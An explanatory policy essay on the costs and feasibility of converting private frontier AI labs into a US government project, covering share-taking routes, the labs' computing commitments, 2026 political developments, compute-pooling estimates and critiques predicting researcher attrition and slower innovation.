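# Transition costs of converting private frontier AI labs into a government project

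## What it would mean to convert a frontier lab into a government project

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. The leading American labs in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all privately owned. Some people argue that the United States should take these labs over and run them as one government project, partly because they expect a single project to move faster than several rivals. Conversion here means moving a lab's work, and its ownership or direction, into a project that the government runs. Transition costs are the one-time losses that the change itself causes. Researchers might resign, training might stop, and owners would want payment and might sue. A takeover speeds up American AI only if the project later gains more time than these losses use up.

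"Nationalization," the usual word for all this, is too broad. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* puts outright seizure at the far end of a range and argues that the real dispute throughout is over who holds the models, who may use them and who decides on their release. It predicts that Washington will first mandate reporting and testing, then require permission for certain training runs and releases, and then move to classified work, secure facilities and government priority over hardware. A takeover would become a serious option only if those measures disappointed, or after a crisis. Everything short of a takeover is soft nationalization, meaning control gradually gained through contracts, rules, stakes and orders without full ownership. The line between soft nationalization and conversion is blurred. A 5 percent nonvoting stake is clearly not conversion,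 but a government that picks the directors and sets the research program has converted the lab, whoever owns the stock.

### The forms a conversion could take

The simplest way to convert a lab is for the government to take all its shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government takes every share, pays the holders $200 million and controls the company. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for such a taking, normally the property's fair market value on the day of the taking, but sets few other limits on what the government may take. Taking a real lab would cost far more. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.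 The stock opened the next day, November 19, at $111.50. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, puts the company's value at that price at around $2 trillion, which raised the cost of a full taking by about a third overnight.

Buying a majority of the stock would be cheaper than buying all of it. In Porcaro's example, the government pays $102 million for 51 percent of the stock and can then hire and fire directors and executives. The other shareholders remain as its unwilling partners. They might sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property too, but Porcaro thinks that argument is harder to win if the business carries on much as before.

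Buying a majority of the stock gives the government control only where votes are proportional to ownership, and at the frontier labs they mostly are not. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the share classes in Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells stock to the public. The public buys Class A shares, which carry votes and a claim on profits. A single Class F share, which the founders vote together, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. Class T stock lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the directors. Buying 51 percent of the ordinary stock would therefore have cost the government roughly $1 trillion at the opening price and still left it outvoted. At OpenAI, Porcaro notes, a nonprofit holds 26 percent of the stock but appoints the whole board. Alphabet,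 Google's parent, gives its founders and other leaders shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one vote and a third class carries none.

In a third form of conversion, the government takes only the control shares, which carry votes or the right to appoint directors but little or no claim on profits. At Anthropic these are the Class T and Class F shares, which together elect every director. Porcaro thinks that just compensation for them would be more than nothing but might be far less than the company's value. He also calls the approach novel, and expects that a court might be skeptical of it, that shareholders would sue, and that engineers could leave.

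Under all three routes, the government takes on the whole company, including its contracts, debts and customers. It could instead requisition particular assets and leave the company in place. Its power to take property covers patents and copyrights as well as land. In a lab, the obvious targets are the code, the chips and the model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). Weights are unusual property because the government could copy them and leave the original running. But requisitioning a lab's assets cannot capture tacit knowledge, the know-how that staff have never written down. It would also miss most of the chips the lab uses, because they belong to somebody else.

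The government might also order several labs to merge, putting their staff, models and computing power under one management. This is the form that would produce a pooling gain, a one-time jump in available computing power when one project can use several labs' chips. The government would need control over each lab, through one of the routes above or a new statute.

Last, the government could hand the work to a contractor-operated laboratory, which the government owns and a private organization runs with staff who are not civil servants. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, works this way. For a frontier lab, the contractor might be the old company. Researchers would then keep their employer and perhaps their pay, while the government would take over the weights and buildings and choose the lab's goals.

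A government could combine these forms, for example by taking the control shares of two labs, merging the labs and then hiring the merged company to run a federal site. Each step would bring its own losses, and a form that costs little money may still cause many staff to leave. The two control shares might cost little if they carried no claim on profits, but staff would learn on the day of the transfer that the government now controlled their lab.

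### What the government would be taking

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it is the first frontier lab to list its own shares. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. By Zvi's reading of the S-1, it took in $35 billion over the preceding twelve months, or more than $6.6 million per employee. That ratio shows how little of the company's value lies in physical property that the government could seize, and employees are free to resign under any form of conversion.

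A government could hold the weights and code more securely than any other part of a lab, but they still depend on the other parts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that the company's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. A project that held the weights would therefore also hold much of the labor that produces the next model, so it would lose less when people left. But the models do that work on computing power that Anthropic largely rents.

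The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, found about $450 billion of cloud rental agreements in Anthropic's draft prospectus, running over seven to ten years and mostly impossible to cancel. They include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Zvi puts total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. The totals probably differ because they cover different things, as Business Today includes leases. On any of these counts, a government that took the shares would inherit one of the largest purchasing obligations in the world. If it took the weights and the staff instead, it would leave those obligations with a company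 that had nothing left to sell, and the cloud providers would be among the first to sue.

InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus computing clusters. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so a government project that inherited it could lose access to the clusters that quickly unless it also took them over.

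Customers pay for much of this. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 30, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. It puts the revenue run rate, which scales recent sales to a full year, at $81 billion on October 31. Business Today reports that more than $70 billion of computing payments are due within twelve months. Those payments are twice the past year's revenue and somewhat less than the current run rate, so Anthropic can meet them from sales only if its customers stay. Some customers, especially those abroad, might leave a supplier that answers to the American government, and a project that gave all its chips to research would have no product to sell them. In either case the Treasury would have to cover the shortfall.

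It would have large cash reserves. Zvi reports $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion raised since the company's founding, and the share sale brought in about $80 billion more. The net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026 is mostly not alarming, because the Wall Street Journal attributes $72 billion of it to accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose in value along with the company. Business Today instead attributes the loss to computing costs.

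A takeover would also dispossess Anthropic's owners. Amazon and Alphabet hold large stakes, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* lists Microsoft, Salesforce and the chipmaker AMD among the other investors. Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought shares through a $26 billion private placement at the time of the listing. Each of the seven founders kept stock worth more than $18 billion. Several of the corporate owners also supply the chips and data centers that the project would need immediately. A dispute over compensation could use up their goodwill, which the accounts don't record.

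Google DeepMind and xAI present a different problem because each is part of a larger company. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names SpaceX as xAI's owner. Neither lab has its own publicly traded shares or a market price. If the government took Alphabet's high-vote stock, it would also get Google Search and YouTube. Taking SpaceX to get xAI would mean taking a rocket company that went public in June at $1.77 trillion. The alternative is a carve-out, which requires deciding which employees, code and data centers belong to the lab. This would be hard at Google, where the same chips serve research, consumer products and cloud customers. A carve-out could also harm labs the government had not yet taken over. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from both Google and SpaceX, and could lose it if those machines moved into a federal project.

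### One-time, lasting and anticipatory costs

Some costs of conversion occur only once. These include the resignations that follow the announcement, the weeks in which a training run stops while engineers move it to a secure site, and the months in which a judge freezes the transfer. The project eventually fills the posts and restarts the run. Compensating shareholders is also a one-time cost, but it moves money from the Treasury to investors and does not delay research unless a dispute over the sum holds up the transfer.

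Lasting costs continue to make the project run less well after the transition is over. Security clearances that slow hiring would be one example, as would federal purchasing rules or the lack of competitive pressure. There may also be lasting gains, such as better protection against theft. When a researcher quits, the loss is one-time if the project hires an equal within six months, but lasting if the project can never match what private employers pay, even if the vacancy opened on the first day. Much of the disagreement over whether a takeover would be worthwhile is about whether such losses would be one-time or lasting.

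Anticipatory costs begin as soon as people expect a takeover. An investor who fears that the state will take a lab for less than its worth pays less for the shares today. A researcher accepts an offer elsewhere, and a board puts its next data center in another country or rewrites the charter so that control is harder to seize. These losses harm the country even if the takeover never happens, and a government that openly weighs the idea for two years may weaken the lab it is considering taking over. Secrecy would avoid some of this, but the first month would be rougher because nobody would have prepared for the handover.

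Readers of Anthropic's S-1 disagree about whether the company has told investors about this danger. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing, but Porcaro thinks the filing may leave out a government seizure of control. Both could be right if the filing warns of nationalization in general but not of the government taking two classes of stock at a reduced price.

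### How the idea entered politics in 2026

The year began with a dispute over how the government could use a lab's models, not over who owned the lab. Anthropic would not agree to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. As Nolan recounts, a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Cairo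 Review regards this as the kind of dispute that makes nationalization plausible, because a developer can veto a use that the state believes it needs.

By early summer, officials were intervening more in the labs' decisions. A June executive order set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government their models before release, but rejected licensing for frontier models. At about the same time, the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review also cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which it interprets as contingency planning.

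Public ownership was also under discussion in the same weeks. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on June 5 Trump spoke to reporters in favor of making the public a partner in the AI companies. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund; Anthropic was not taking part. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) puts the stake OpenAI reportedly discussed at 5 percent and argues that any such holding should be passive, with its voting rights capped or suspended.

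Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, as PYMNTS described it shortly before he was due to introduce it, would require the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to transfer half of their stock to a government-owned sovereign wealth fund. The government's shares would carry votes, and it would have as many seats on each board as the other owners. At Anthropic, the stock alone would not give the government control, because the founders' Class F share outvotes all the others on ordinary matters. The board seats would matter more, but they would only let the government block decisions. For xAI, the stock would have to come from SpaceX. The bill therefore stops just short of converting the labs into a government project, although a statute that can reassign half a company's stock could also rewrite its voting rules.

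On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Two days later Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that when TIME magazine asked the president about stakes in the two labs, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that". In October he created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to report, so its findings are due early in 2027, when there will be a new Congress. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The result matters to any conversion because shareholders would probably argue that a president cannot seize a company without approval from Congress. It also gives Sanders's side of the Senate control of the agenda, though any bill Congress passed would still need Trump's signature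 or enough votes to override his veto.

No step toward taking over a frontier lab had become public by December 2. The closest events involved Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the labs use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post in late November and regained it, and Trump said he had talked the board into reinstating him, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had considered using the act as leverage over the board. A Pentagon official denies that the conversations took place. Trump has since mused about a government stake in Nvidia, which would add to the 41 stakes counted in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

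Court papers about another of those holdings, the stake in the chipmaker Intel, show how the government can obtain shares without a taking. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports from an unsealed shareholder lawsuit that in 2025 a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board materials also included the line "rejection will have consequences". Intel gave up 9.9 percent of its stock, plus warrants. The government's leverage was grant money that Congress had already set aside for chipmakers. Frontier labs do not depend on such grants, but they need permits, power, export licenses and federal customers. A lab's board that received the same message might hand over shares or board seats before any court had ruled on what the government was entitled to take.

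## Why advocates expect a government project to be faster

Advocates of a government project rarely give speed as their first reason. The best-known forecast is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models) and expects it to build its computing cluster in record time. But his main arguments are about security and control. He thinks that no private company can keep its models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that competing labs would neglect safety.

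Aschenbrenner thinks the labs could work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, through contracts or a joint venture, without necessarily being nationalized. He does not expect the government to be efficient. His model is the atomic bomb project, which the physicist Leo Szilard believed had lost at least a year to slow officials. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the government to start early, to allow the couple of years it would need to tighten security, prepare officials and "build a functioning merged lab".

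Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his forecasts against events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones had failed so far. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for a project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

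The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 members approved the report. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would also give the industry's supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. Although people cite the recommendation in favor of nationalization, it describes a plan to buy from private labs and mentions neither a takeover nor a merger.

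*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario from 2025 whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, includes a plan to pool computing power by force. By August 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, all American companies together have 70 percent, and China's single merged project has 10 percent. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' data centers, which would raise its share to 50 percent. A note in the scenario calls this a political and legal "nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests buying them off. In August 2026, co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth spelling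 out even if it is unlikely.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the most prominent lab leader to have spoken in favor of a government project. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Futurism also quotes him saying that he didn't know and that it didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". He did not suggest in these remarks that a government project would be faster. His later proposals leave the labs in private hands. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in April he called for a "New Deal" to prepare for superintelligence, which critics dismissed as cover for avoiding regulation. In a letter about secure computing power for cyber defense, OpenAI offers its models to American defenders, much as a contractor would.

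Some supporters of public ownership have no interest in a race. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into agencies that provide AI as a public good, with their research run like that of the national laboratories. The argument that a government project would be faster therefore has fewer committed supporters than the argument for having one, and much of it must be pieced together from the mechanisms these writers describe.

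### Where the extra speed would come from

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working together for months, so a lab's chip supply limits the size of the models it can train. If three labs with a million chips each merged, the project could train one model on up to three million. Chips also limit research, because staff test new methods by training smaller models. This limit is central to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which 300,000 copies of an AI model do research at about 50 times human speed but speed up progress on methods only about 50 times, because they lack the computing power to run enough experiments. If AI systems keep taking over research work, as Anthropic says is happening in its own lab, chips will become scarcer relative to researchers and pooling chips will matter more.

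Rival labs also repeat one another's work. Each trains its own large model, prepares its own data and finds out for itself which ideas fail. A merged project could do much of this once. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note skeptical of centralization overall, lists lower spending for the same returns as a possible advantage of a single project. But this saving overlaps heavily with the gain from pooled chips. When a merged project cancels two duplicate training runs, the chips it frees are the same ones it adds to its main run, so an estimate that includes both gains counts those chips twice. The only additional gain is the researchers' time.

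A merger would also let the labs share methods. Aschenbrenner points out that labs now keep their most important techniques secret, whereas a few years earlier they published them. If one lab has found a way to train a model with half the usual computing power, its rivals can't use it now, but every team could after a merger. The gain depends on how different the labs' secrets are, which outsiders can't easily tell. If OpenAI and Anthropic have independently found the same tricks, they would gain little by sharing them. Part of the gain would last, however, because the whole project could use each new discovery immediately.

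Only a government can offer a project faster permits and power. Private companies already build data centers very quickly. Berg and Ho (2025) report in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, that xAI assembled its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive. Power plants take much longer: judging by past projects, about five years for a plant of more than 3 gigawatts. Berg and Ho think the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize a project's orders for generating equipment and to requisition electricity from existing plants nearby.

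The government could give private labs the same help with power and permits. The Commission's DX rating was meant for private companies, and officials can speed up a permit for a data center that OpenAI owns. This help is a reason for conversion only if the government would do more for its own project than for a company. It might, because Congress would probably override local objections sooner for a defense project than for a company with billionaire founders.

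Protection from theft is different because it preserves a lead without speeding up research. If American labs were eight months ahead and a spy copied their newest model, China would gain up to eight months overnight, but American research would continue at the same pace. Aschenbrenner thinks this protection is enough on its own to justify a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set one up, claims that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

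If that is right, preventing theft may matter more than any gain in speed. But security also slows work down. Aschenbrenner's own list of security measures includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to quit. Forethought adds that a single project might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defenses were ready. The government could also provide or require strong security at several private labs, so a takeover may not be necessary to get this advantage, just as it may not be for faster permits.

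### How much time pooling would gain

The gain from pooled chips is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose the largest training runs use *g* times more computing power each year, and a merger multiplies the leading lab's computing power by *n*. The merged project can then start a run that the lab would otherwise have reached *t* years later, where *g* to the power *t* equals *n*. Solving for *t* gives:

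*t* = ln *n* / ln *g*

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, merging three equal labs would save ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months, and merging two would save about five months. At fourfold growth, the rate in an earlier Epoch report, merging three labs would save nine and a half months and merging two would save six. A merger saves less time when growth is faster because each lab would reach the same scale sooner on its own.

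Real labs differ in size, so the gain from a merger depends on how the combined computing power compares with what the largest lab already has. If the leader has as many chips as the other two labs put together, merging all three only doubles its computing power and gains five months. The plan in *AI 2027* would raise OpenBrain's share from 20 to 50 percent, a factor of 2.5. On the fivefold annual trend, that would gain just under seven months in return for the legal difficulties.

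The government would contribute few chips of its own. The largest machine planned for the national laboratories, Solstice at Argonne, will have 100,000 GPUs, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. Private labs use far more than that, so nearly all the computing power in a merged project would come from the companies it absorbed.

Merging the labs produces a jump in computing power only once. Suppose a project merges three labs in January and starts eight months ahead of the trend. If its computing power then grows as fast as the labs' would have, it will still be about eight months ahead two years later. To move further ahead, it would have to buy chips faster than the labs would have.

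Eight months is also close to a ceiling, because it assumes that every chip can work on the same run. The labs use different kinds of chips, in data centers hundreds of miles apart. Berg and Ho cite an estimate that Google's own chips made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on them. If a third of the combined chips couldn't join the main run, merging three equal labs would gain only as much as merging two, about five months. The remaining chips could still run experiments or serve customers. Engineers would also need time to make the different systems work together before the run could start.

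Finally, the formula measures computing power, and an eight-month lead in computing power may not be an eight-month lead in what the models can do. Models also improve through better methods and data, which don't triple with the number of chips. Tripling computing power is also a small gain by the standards of this field. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use, it covers about an eighth of the distance between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the much larger training run that Berg and Ho think a national project could manage.

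### How large a national project could get

Berg and Ho imagine a government project that combines most of the private sector's AI chips and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They estimate that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. Such a run would be about 500 times larger than the largest that Epoch knew of in mid-2025 and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. On the earlier trend of fourfold growth a year, private labs would reach roughly that scale at the end of the decade, about two years later.

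Berg and Ho reach this figure in two ways. The first uses the spending of earlier government projects. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025 terms. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at the Apollo level, with four-fifths going to hardware, each dollar buying 30 percent more computing power every year, and the chips running for 100 days at 40 percent of their full speed. That gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For the second estimate, they extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and assume that one project gets most of the chips sold in the United States. By 2027, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, which would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

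Power supply would not prevent this. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and Berg and Ho argue that the government could concentrate most of it in one place.

About half of the two-year gain comes from consolidation alone. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give it four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project, which they equate to about a year of progress. The formula above gives a similar figure of 10 to 12 months on the fivefold trend. This exceeds the eight months for three labs because Berg and Ho pool most of the country's AI chips, including many that belong to cloud companies and serve ordinary customers. A government that took over only the labs would not get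 those chips.

The rest of the gain depends on spending and power, and growth in private spending has weakened this part of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of GDP and more than twice Apollo's share at its peak. The comparison isn't exact, since several companies divide this money and much of it serves customers. But the private sector could now match a government that spent at the Apollo rate. If government money replaced private investment rather than adding to it, total spending could fall.

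Berg and Ho acknowledge other things that could go wrong. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. A surge in orders would raise chip prices. Some steps also have to happen in sequence, however many chips a project owns. Engineers do smaller trial runs to find problems before a training run far larger than any previous one, and Berg and Ho suspect that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also assume ample investment and political support, and say that they set aside the main difficulties of obtaining the chips. Their estimated gain of two years therefore doesn't account for transition costs. Aschenbrenner's "couple years" to set up a merged lab would be about as long as that gain, though the labs could keep working during some of the preparation.

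### Whether one project would innovate less

The main objection to the case for speed is that competition itself speeds up progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that reducing the number of projects could reduce innovation. Rival labs try different approaches, and if one lab succeeds with an approach the others dismissed, they can copy it. A merged project with one research director might never have tried it. Rivalry also pushes each lab to move quickly, because a lab that falls behind loses customers and staff. A merged project would have no American competitor that could benefit from its delays.

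Forethought weighs the gain from pooling computing power ("compute amalgamation") against this loss and two others. A centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by centralizing its own work or by trying to slow the Americans down, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. Forethought does not claim to know which effect is larger. Its best guess is that centralization would be bad overall because of the danger of concentrated power, so its conclusion would stand even if a single project were faster.

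Advocates can reasonably reply that one project can make several bets in parallel. The Manhattan Project developed uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time and tried several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work. Forethought accepts that teams inside a single project could still race one another. Advocates can also point to China as a source of competitive pressure. The Commission's recommendation is about a race, and leaders who believed their project was a few months ahead of Beijing would have reason to hurry.

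Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) offers a way to judge when that reply works. It argues that a Manhattan-style effort can greatly shorten the path to AGI once researchers understand the problem well enough to have a clear roadmap. Before then, money and central direction help less. A merged project would lose little by giving up rival approaches if progress now comes mainly from scaling up methods the labs already know, but it could lose a lot if progress still depends on ideas that most researchers would reject. The growth in training runs suggests that scale matters a great deal, but labs also guard their methods closely, which suggests that scale is not all that matters.

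The reply is weaker on the question of who decides which approaches to pursue. Rival companies that disagree can each pursue their own approach with their own investors' money, but an official in a single project who doubts an approach can cancel it everywhere. The Manhattan Project could pursue several approaches at once partly because its budget was almost unlimited, whereas an AI project would have to divide a fixed stock of chips among teams that all wanted more. Even a modest slowdown would matter because it would continue every year. A project that advanced a fifth more slowly than competing labs would lose an eight-month lead in about three and a half years.

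## Why others expect a takeover to fail, or propose control without one

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard argues that a determined government can get whatever control it wants over a lab, but that the lab will no longer be at the frontier once it does. This challenges the case for speed, which assumes that the government would receive the labs in working order. jhallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab and wrote the essay in early 2026, after the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

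### How coercion could defeat itself

Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act on heavy industry. A steel mill follows a known process, so it can keep making steel whoever gives the orders. According to jhallard, a frontier lab has no such process. Its researchers make hurried guesses about which methods to scale up, and a training run can succeed or fail for reasons nobody understands. A leading lab also benefits from three feedback loops, each of which can also run in reverse. Its users supply data for training the next model. Its revenue raises its valuation, which brings in money for chips and staff. Its coding models help its engineers build better ones.

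To show how, the author invents a dispute and assumes, without examining the law, that the government wins it. The Pentagon first makes Anthropic supply an existing model without the usual restrictions, but that model is out of date within three months. The Pentagon then gets the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance requests because training built the refusals into its weights. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to retrain the model without them. The damage begins with this forced retraining, while the owners still hold all their shares.

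Effort falls first. Employees who resent the order stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, so the lab takes twice as long as usual to deliver the retrained model. This happens only if research depends on extra effort that no contract can demand, and enough staff object to the order to withhold that effort. Employees who agreed with the government, or who thought the country was in danger, might work harder.

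Next, three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. So few resignations matter only if a handful of people account for much of the lab's progress. Those people must also be rich enough to give up their unvested stock and have somewhere better to go. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a rival lab can hire them immediately. But if the government converted every American lab at once, they would have to join a startup, move abroad or leave the field.

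The resignations force the lab to reorganize. New staff have to learn fragile systems that the people who left understood, managers spend their time on staffing, and projects unrelated to the government's order slow down too. How long this lasts depends on how much of the knowledge is tacit. A team would recover sooner if it had documented its work well or could use its AI models to explain the code to newcomers.

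Investors then notice the conflict and the departures, and start to price in the chance that the government will requisition the lab's assets. The lab's valuation falls, and it struggles to raise money for chips it has already agreed to buy. This assumes that the lab can't pay its bills without new investment, and that investors expect the government to pay less than the company is worth. In early 2026 the author put the labs' valuations at about 25 times revenue. In November, nine months after its dispute with the Pentagon became public, Anthropic's opening share price still implied a valuation of about 25 times its revenue run rate. A dispute over contract terms evidently wasn't enough to start the decline, although investors might react differently to an order that the courts had upheld.

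The government now faces a problem it created. Anthropic owes the big cloud companies so much that its failure would hurt them too, so the government guarantees its loans and computing contracts. In return it demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Security clearances limit which staff may discuss a project, and research slows to the pace of a defense contractor. The government doesn't have to act until the lab is in distress. An outright takeover would avoid the funding crisis, because the Treasury would be responsible for the lab from the first day, but staff would probably still need clearances.

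Finally, customers move to better models from other companies. The lab loses their revenue and usage data, and employees who had stayed for their stock leave as its value falls. The government then controls a lab that has fallen behind. Customers can leave like this only if rival labs have avoided similar treatment and have better models to sell. Losing customers would also matter less to a government project that had already decided to use its chips for research.

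If seven steps each had an independent 80 percent chance of happening, all seven would happen only about one time in five. This calculation is a little unfair to jhallard, because each step makes the next more likely, and the early ones cause delay even if the later ones never follow. Lost effort, resignations and reorganization could follow any change of control. The financial steps apply less well to conversion, because they describe a private company under pressure, and a government that bought the company outright could prevent them by spending enough.

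The scenario also has the government coerce one uncooperative lab while its rivals carry on. The author calls this a deliberate simplification and expects wider coercion to lower valuations across the industry and send researchers abroad or into open-source work. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that whole labs probably couldn't follow them, because the executive branch could use existing export controls to stop a company from moving large numbers of chips, and other laws to block the payments a move would require. Individual researchers could still leave, but most of the computing power would stay.

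### The case for waiting

The most serious objection to this chain, raised by its own author, is that the labs are trying to automate as much of their research as possible, and staff who are easier to replace have less power to resist. The author expects support, operations and finance jobs to shrink first, followed by software engineering. Perhaps 50 researchers with irreplaceable judgment would remain, or perhaps that number would keep falling too. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee automated research would look more like an ordinary defense contractor, and the government knows how to replace executives or threaten them with personal liability.

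A patient government could therefore lose less by taking control later. jhallard thinks this may be the most likely outcome in the long run, but doubts that politicians will wait, because all their incentives are to act now.

Waiting also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's reasons for starting early, since it would leave the labs exposed to foreign spies for longer. If automated research sharply speeds up AI progress, the labs might become easy to take over just when an interruption would do the most damage. Waiting works best if automation weakens the staff's bargaining power well before it produces the systems that the government wants to control. Anthropic's statements about how much of its code its models write are only partial evidence of whether automation has begun to weaken that power.

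### Losses that would continue after the transition

Free-market critics would object to a government project even if every researcher stayed. Like Forethought, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, fears that less competition would reduce innovation. In a June 2026 article, he also warns that if officials chose which companies and technical approaches to support, the labs would have reason to please officials instead of trying to outdo one another.

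His historical example comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to protect the companies already in it. President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the only effective way to help passengers was to abolish the agency, and he worked with Carter's administration and Congress to do so.

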